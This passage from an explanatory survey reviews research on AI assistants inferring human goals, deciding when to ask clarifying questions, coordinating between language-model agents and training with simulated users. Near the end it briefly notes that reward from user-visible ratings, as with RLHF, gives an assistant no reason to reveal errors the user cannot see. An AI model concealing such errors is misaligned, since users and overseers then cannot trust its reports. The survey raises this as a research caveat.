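| Simulated human | AI that expects her to ignore its moves | AI that expects her to infer its goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI's moves | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Infers the AI's goal | 0.66 | 0.77 |

An AI that expects a person to infer the goal does somewhat worse when she doesn't, as Milli and Dragan's pragmatic robot did. But the gain when she does infer it is about twice as large as the loss when she doesn't. By these figures, an AI that expects the inference does better on average than one that doesn't if more than about a third of people make it.

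The researchers then assigned 400 people to five groups, each of which played 30 games with a different AI. The AI that took account of people's beliefs did significantly better than all the others. An AI that used only the model of how people move did no better, within statistical error, than one trained with a varied set of artificial partners and no human data.

However, people are not especially good at inferring an AI's goal from its moves. In another experiment, 300 people watched short sequences of moves and tried to identify each player's goal. They were right only 55% to 60% of the time with AI policies that were not rewarded for being clear, compared with about 50% for guessing. Their accuracy rose substantially when the researchers rewarded the AI for making its goal easy to infer. The AI in the main experiment had a similar incentive, because its simulated partner acted on what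 she inferred. It may therefore have succeeded partly by making its intentions more obvious.

### How much is it worth to know what she wants?

In *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference*, Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that acts on the probability it assigns to each of nine subtasks the human might be pursuing. Finishing a subtask earns 100 points and each step loses 2. All the humans were simulated and made random errors in their moves and in their choice of subtask.

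Over 200 trials, Lin and colleagues' policy averaged 775 points, compared with 769 for the best of three simpler methods, a difference worth about three steps. The policy earned 773 when it had no information about what the human intended and 776 when it knew her intention exactly. One of the simpler methods, which acts on its single best guess about her intention, gained 14 points from the same knowledge. Lin and colleagues' policy plans well enough under uncertainty to do without most of that information, at least in this task. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how such a policy would perform where a wrong guess has serious consequences.

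### Paying for questions

An AI system can ask its human partner for information when a wrong guess would have serious consequences. *Knowing When to Ask* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for search-and-rescue drones that works out which questions are needed to choose a route. The planner first uses a language model to identify the target, and if several objects fit the instruction, it asks the operator which one is meant. It then lists the possible routes and the uncertain obstacles that affect them.

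Let s be what the robot knows about the obstacles. The planner minimizes the expected cost of questions:

V(s) = min over U of [λ₁ + |U|λ₂ + E V(s′)]

U is the set of obstacles to ask about next, λ₁ is the penalty for interrupting the operator, λ₂ is the penalty for checking each obstacle, and s′ is the robot's information after the answer. V is zero once every remaining possibility leads to the same route.

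In the simulations, λ₁ is 10 and λ₂ is 1. Suppose a shortcut is open only if the drone can pass both a fire and a net. The robot estimates a 5% chance that the fire is passable and a 50% chance that the net is. Asking about both at once carries a penalty of 12. Asking about the net first carries an average penalty of 11 + 0.5 × 11 = 16.5, because half the time the robot must interrupt again to ask about the fire. Asking about the fire first carries an average penalty of 11 + 0.05 × 11 = 11.55, because the answer will probably rule out the shortcut.

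Fang and colleagues tested the planner with a real drone in an indoor space, using three spoken commands such as an instruction to fetch medicine from "the box" when there were several boxes. The results were:

| Method | Success | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 33% | 0 |
| Asks about every uncertainty | 100% | 2.7 |
| Asks only what affects the route | 100% | 1.3 |

The robot that never asked flew to the nearest box when the command didn't specify one, and that box was actually an obstacle.

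Under this formula, the robot keeps asking until it is sure of the best route, even if a safe detour would be only slightly longer. A planner that included route length in the same calculation could decide that the question wasn't worth asking.

The system can also work without speech, by inferring the human's next task from her distance to each task and her direction of movement. If the task needs both of them, the robot joins her, and if she can do it alone, the robot usually goes to a different one. In tests with a drone and a ground vehicle driven by a person, this reduced the average completion time from 27.6 to 20.6 seconds. The comparison robot went to the nearest unfinished task, so almost any attention to the human might have helped. The experiments also didn't measure how operators felt about being interrupted, which λ₁ is supposed to represent.

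### Do the tests require hidden information?

If agents can score well in a cooperative game without using private information, a high score doesn't show that they can handle it. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) checked whether private information matters in 37 scenarios from widely used benchmarks. (MARL stands for multi-agent reinforcement learning.) They trained agents with two standard methods and examined how the agents behaved.

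The first check was whether memory helps, since an agent usually needs to remember what it has seen to infer something hidden. Agents with memory did significantly better in only 16 of the 37 scenarios. Memory made no significant difference in any of the 16 Overcooked scenarios, including 11 from a newer version designed to hide information from the players.

The second check tested whether one agent's private information helps predict its teammate's action once the teammate's own history is known. It did in 26 of the 37 scenarios, including 1 of 5 kitchens in the original Overcooked and 9 of 11 in the newer version, which fits the purpose of the redesign.

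The figure of 26 is hard to interpret, though. An agent in a Dec-POMDP chooses its action using only its own history, so once that history is fully known, a teammate's private information can't improve a prediction of the action. Any improvement must come from how the researchers approximate the history or from estimation errors. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are noisy and describe the trained agents rather than what each game requires. For example, Hanabi failed both checks, although its players can't see their own cards.

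The memory results are easier to interpret. They are a concern for research on hidden information because, by Zhang and colleagues' count, more than 700 papers have used Overcooked to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game is a much stronger test of memory, since their assistant was useless without it.

But the agents in Tessera and colleagues' study always played with the partners they had trained with. A new partner's habits are hidden even when the whole kitchen is visible, and memory can help an agent discover them. Zhang and colleagues could estimate a partner's skill from their agent's internal state, and the estimates became more accurate as the game went on. In one situation, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, expecting the partner to add another. With a less skilled partner, it more often walked to the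 other pot and added the last onion itself, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

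## Can language models plan with partners who hold other parts of the goal?

Someone asks a language model to book her a flight to London. She knows whether she cares more about price or journey time, but the model doesn't. Their conversation is an assistance game in which θ is what she wants, every message is an action, and the booking earns the shared reward. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) treats the user as part of the environment, because her reaction to each answer determines what the model sees next. This gives the assistance POMDP from Shah's pie example, in which asking a question is one kind of action among others.

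### What is a question worth?

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a standard formula from decision theory. Let b be the model's belief about θ, and let U(θ, a) be the value of ending the conversation with action a. Acting now is worth

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

A question q is worth the expected improvement in that value:

VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b)

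The sum runs over the possible answers y, and b_y is the belief after answer y. The model subtracts a fixed penalty per question from each question's value and asks the question with the highest result. It acts once no question's value exceeds the penalty.

Suppose there are two flights:

| She cares most about | Cheap flight with a stop | Direct flight |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 10 | 6 |
| Time | 2 | 10 |

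If the model puts the probability that price matters more at 0.7, the expected value is 7.6 points for the cheap flight and 7.2 for the direct one. Asking which matters more would raise the expected value to 10, a gain of 2.4. If asking deducts 1 point, the model should ask. If it were 95% sure that price matters more, the cheap flight would be worth 9.6 and asking would add only 0.4, so it should book without asking.

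An indirect question is worth less. Say the model asks whether the trip is for work, and 80% of people who care about time would say yes, compared with 30% of people who care about price. It should book the direct flight after a yes and the cheap one after a no, for an expected value of

(0.21 × 6 + 0.24 × 10) + (0.49 × 10 + 0.06 × 2) = 8.68

The question is worth 1.08, which barely covers its cost.

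Many systems instead ask a question whenever the model's confidence falls below some threshold, regardless of how much a correct answer matters. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, a correct guess about an animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. If a model is 80% sure in both cases, a question that reveals the right answer raises its expected score by 0.2 points for the animal and 2 points for the diagnosis. If each question deducts 0.5 points, the model should ask only about the diagnosis.

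The language model itself estimates how likely each possible user goal is, proposes questions with a short list of possible answers, and predicts how a user with each goal would reply. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, which covered guessing games, diagnosis, flights and online shopping. The researchers chose the penalty for asking a question, so the results don't measure how much questions bother real users. The method also looks only one question ahead, so it can stop asking too early when two answers together would change the plan but neither would alone.

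Users also decide how much to say. In an example from *GTAlign* (2025), a user can ask a vague or a detailed question. If the model always gives a quick direct answer, a detailed question isn't worth the user's effort, and if the user is always vague, a quick answer is the model's best reply. Each then earns 1 point, although both could earn 3 if the user gave details and the model added follow-up questions to a good answer. This isn't an assistance game, because the user and the model have separate payoffs, but a pair with a shared reward can get stuck in the same way, like the robot that always grinds beans.

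### Half the rules each

Two models working together may each hold facts that the other needs. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a tabletop puzzle in which two players have to put objects into four corner bins. The rules determine where each object goes, for example by requiring two objects to share a row, but each player knows only some of the rules. Each player can reach only the middle of the table and its own side. Moving an object, sharing a rule and asking about an object each take one turn.

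The researchers fine-tuned small open models on example games, in versions that could ask, share, do both or do neither. They also added a *verifier*, a program that checks up to four candidate actions and picks the first that is physically possible, does not repeat old information and fits the rules the player knows. It combines rules too: if A shares a row with B, and B with C, then A shares a row with C. The best-performing models, all based on Llama 3.1 8B, solved this share of the puzzles:

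| The model may | Two copies, no verifier | Two copies, with verifier | With a person, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask and share | 58.7% | 89.3% | 92.2% |
| Ask, and share only when asked | 56.7% | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Share but not ask | 37.0% | 65.3% | 77.8% |
| Neither | 84.7% | 94.3% | 91.1% |

Adding the verifier led to large gains, even though it gave players no information about their partner's rules. This shows that many failures came from players reasoning poorly about what they already knew. GPT-4o improved from 51% to 80% without fine-tuning.

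Asking worked better than sharing. A player only has to know what it is missing to ask a useful question, but it has to guess what its partner is missing to volunteer something useful. When models could share but not ask, 79% of the rules they shared were redundant. The worst combination paired a player that could share but not ask with one that shared only when asked. The first player could not ask for the second's rules, and even with the verifier the pair solved only 41% of the puzzles.

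The silent models did well by trial and error. A wrong guess used one turn, the same as a question, so they had little reason to talk. The same strategy would do much worse if a wrong placement broke the object.

The 30 people in the human study needed about 19 steps per game whether they played with the silent model or the one that could ask for and share information. But the silent model made 3.6 rejected placements per game, compared with 1.9 for the other, and people found it the most confusing of the four models. They still sent it about three messages per game, although it never replied. A benchmark that counted only successes and steps would have scored the two models equally.

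### Does more conversation help?

*MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of models a fixed amount of text and varied how many messages they could divide it into. In one game, a model describes a photograph and its partner has to find it among six. Extra turns shouldn't hurt, since the players could always spread one long message over several short ones, and should help if the partner uses them to ask about the details that matter.

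In most of the games, the models' performance stayed flat or fell as the number of turns rose. In the photograph game, the models tended to answer too soon. Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four turns on average when it could have used sixteen. More turns helped in a game about finding the one person listed in two databases, but often because the models had more chances to guess. Eisenstein and colleagues found similar trends in newer Gemini models. People did about as well as the models while using less text, and their conversations were more coherent.

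These games test whether players can exchange information. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) also tests whether they can agree. Two copies of a model each see a maze with about half the squares hidden, and both must approve every move. Nearly all of the 32 models tested did worse in pairs than alone, including many that could solve the maze alone when given both partial maps.

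Some pairs failed because the partners used different conventions. Two copies of Grok 3 exchanged coordinates, but one wrote the row first and the other read the column first. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so nothing alerted them to the mistake. OpenAI's o3 avoided this by defining its coordinates in its opening message. Letting a stronger model write the first few messages before a weaker one took over closed much of the performance gap.

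Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) show in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* that a message that only proposes an action can leave out too much. Suppose Alice and Bob have to answer yes or no, and the probability that yes is right starts at 0.5 and changes with three coin tosses. Heads on the first toss adds 0.20 and tails subtracts 0.20. The second toss changes the probability by 0.15 and the third by 0.10. On both of these tosses, heads moves the probability in the same direction as the previous change, and tails moves it in the opposite direction. Alice sees the first and third tosses, and Bob sees the second.

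The tosses are heads, tails, heads. If they exchange probabilities, Alice says 0.70 and Bob says 0.55. She can tell from his number that he saw tails, so she lowers her probability to 0.45 and correctly chooses no. If they exchange only their preferred answers, Alice says yes. Bob would say yes at either 0.55 or 0.85, so she learns nothing from his reply and keeps her wrong answer. This happens for a quarter of all possible toss sequences.

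The argument depends on the stated probabilities being accurate. Shi and colleagues had copies of GPT-5 and of three smaller models (GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-4.1-mini) exchange probabilities about the next move in a maze. This worked at best slightly better than exchanging proposed moves. The researchers then trained a small network on 100 mazes with known answers to correct each model's probabilities. The correction at least doubled the success rate after four rounds.

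Part of that gain has little to do with conversation, because the mazes ran from the top left to the bottom right and the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that overrode any preference for up or left worked about as well as the trained network. For GPT-5, the network did slightly better than the rule.

Sending more text didn't help either. When GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano passed on their full responses instead, they solved almost none of the mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% when it saw the whole maze. These tests counted only the last speaker's choice, so they measured how well the models combined information, not whether they could agree.

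### Sharing facts and settling on a plan

*LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 180 tasks that helps to separate these two problems. In some tasks, models plan a menu when the ingredients and tastes are only partly known. In others, a leader and two workers divide up jobs when each knows only some of the resources. A plan's score is its reward as a percentage of the best possible reward, or zero if it breaks a constraint. The researchers tested seven models, with up to six rounds of discussion.

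For the job-sharing tasks, they also gave some teams all the information and let them discuss it, and gave all the information to a single model that had to decide at once. Without calculation tools, the average scores were:

| Model | Team with split information | Team with all the information | One model with all the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 | 95.5 | 91.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5 | 87.8 | 79.8 |
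| GLM-4.7 | 60.1 | 79.5 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.7 | 55.0 | 40.5 |

Having to exchange information lowered teams' scores by 5 to 34 points compared with teams that already knew everything. But the fully informed teams scored 4 to 21 points higher than a single model, apparently because discussion let them correct mistakes.

The form of the information also affected performance. When tastes were given as numbers, two copies of GPT-5.1 planned menus almost as well as one copy that knew everything, scoring 95.6 against 96.7. When tastes were described partially and in words, the pair scored 56.0 and the single copy scored 90.7.

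Having a good plan available didn't guarantee that the team would adopt it. In the job-sharing tasks, GPT-5.1 could use a solver whose final suggestions would have scored 96.7 on average. The team never adopted any of these suggestions exactly, and its own decisions scored 76.1. Wang and colleagues turned off the models' internal reasoning, so the scores may understate what these models can do. They also had no human teams for comparison.

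Poor instructions can hinder joint planning even when nobody lacks information. In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) used a Lego task in which three directors each see one side of a structure and tell a builder what to do. A single GPT-4.1-mini that saw all three sides increased completion of the structure by 62 percentage points in 20 turns. When copies of the model played the directors and the builder, and all of them could see all three sides, the gain was only 10 points. It fell to about 6 when each director saw only one side. The drop from 62 to 10 probably exaggerates the difficulty of giving instructions, because the single builder also received a list of suitable moves at each step.

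VanderHoeven and colleagues then examined which faults in the instructions, all unintentional, did the most damage. Inaccurate descriptions were the worst, followed by irrelevant instructions, such as a director asking for changes to a wall that was already finished, and then overlong instructions. Giving two instructions at once made almost no difference.

Prompting the builder to interpret instructions pragmatically raised the gain from 5.8 to 8.7 points when GPT-4.1-mini played the directors. With GPT-5.4-mini as the directors, the prompt made no significant difference, perhaps because their instructions already worked for a builder that took them literally. The researchers also tried a newer builder, GPT-5.6-Luna, but none of these experiments covers the strongest models of late 2026. Those models might do better, since models improved greatly from one generation to the next in Chirra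 and colleagues' cooking and card games.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

Standard RLHF rewards a model for one response at a time, which favors a complete-looking answer over a useful question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward each message for how the conversation is likely to end. Writing θ for the user's goal, the reward for message m after history h is

E[R(h, m, f; θ)]

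where f is the rest of the conversation. R adds a score for completing the task to a score for engaging the user, and subtracts a penalty for length. To estimate the average, another language model plays a user who knows θ, and the conversation continues for a few turns. The assistant never sees θ.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model writes the code at once and wrongly assumes she wants common words removed. The trained model first asks how she wants the text split. A judge that rated single responses for helpfulness preferred the immediate code. The reward for the whole conversation was higher when the model asked first, because the question led to working code.

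Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way. With simulated users, its success on coding problems rose from 9.3% to 13.0%, compared with 11.0% for the same model prompted to ask questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

In a study with 201 people writing documents, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. Some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given. This is the best evidence so far that rewarding a model for whole conversations can help real users, although the study tested a small model on one kind of task.

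### Who plays the user?

Suh and colleagues found that such gains depend on the simulated user. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with the same method and judges, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a language model told to act like a user, and another was the same language model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to ChatGPT.

They then asked 283 people to work on a piece of writing while choosing between replies from two assistants. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 51% of its comparisons with the untrained model, which is no better than chance. The one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58% against the untrained model and 57% against the other trained assistant.

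Models role-playing as users tend to be cooperative and to write clear, predictable messages, while real users leave things out, rephrase confusingly and get frustrated. In tests by Suh and colleagues, an assistant trained with a role-playing simulator averaged 88.5 out of 100 with that simulator but 72.9 with a fine-tuned one. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 82.5 with that simulator and 88.7 with the role-playing one, which it had never trained with. On a benchmark of real requests, the fine-tuned simulator was a better training partner when built on a larger model, but the role-playing one was not.

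CollabLLM also used a role-playing simulator, and real users liked the resulting model. Suh and colleagues' result doesn't refute that finding, because the two studies differ in their assistants, their rewards and how people compared the models. But their result shows that success with a simulated user is weak evidence of success with people. Laidlaw and colleagues' tests with unrealistically efficient Minecraft builders suggested the same.

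A simulator can also provide the reward for training an assistant. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulated users to rate each of the assistant's responses privately before replying. Private ratings are useful because people often don't say when they are dissatisfied. In the study's real conversations, only 14% of the labeled replies criticized the assistant. Assistants trained with these ratings were about as good as those trained with a separate judge, and training them took less than half the computation.

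The private ratings reflect only faults that a user could notice. This makes the simulator more realistic, but, as with RLHF and hidden error messages, it gives the assistant no reason to reveal an error that the user can't see.

None of these training methods solves an assistance game. They train the assistant against a user whose policy is fixed, and they don't require it to keep an explicit belief about θ. The Minecraft assistant of Laidlaw and colleagues does keep such a belief, but its training also holds the user's policy fixed, and no one seems to have published a language model trained this way yet. Real users change how they write as they get to know an assistant. For example, a user who has learned that the assistant always asks about dates may stop including them in her requests, and a simulator trained on other people's conversations can't predict that.
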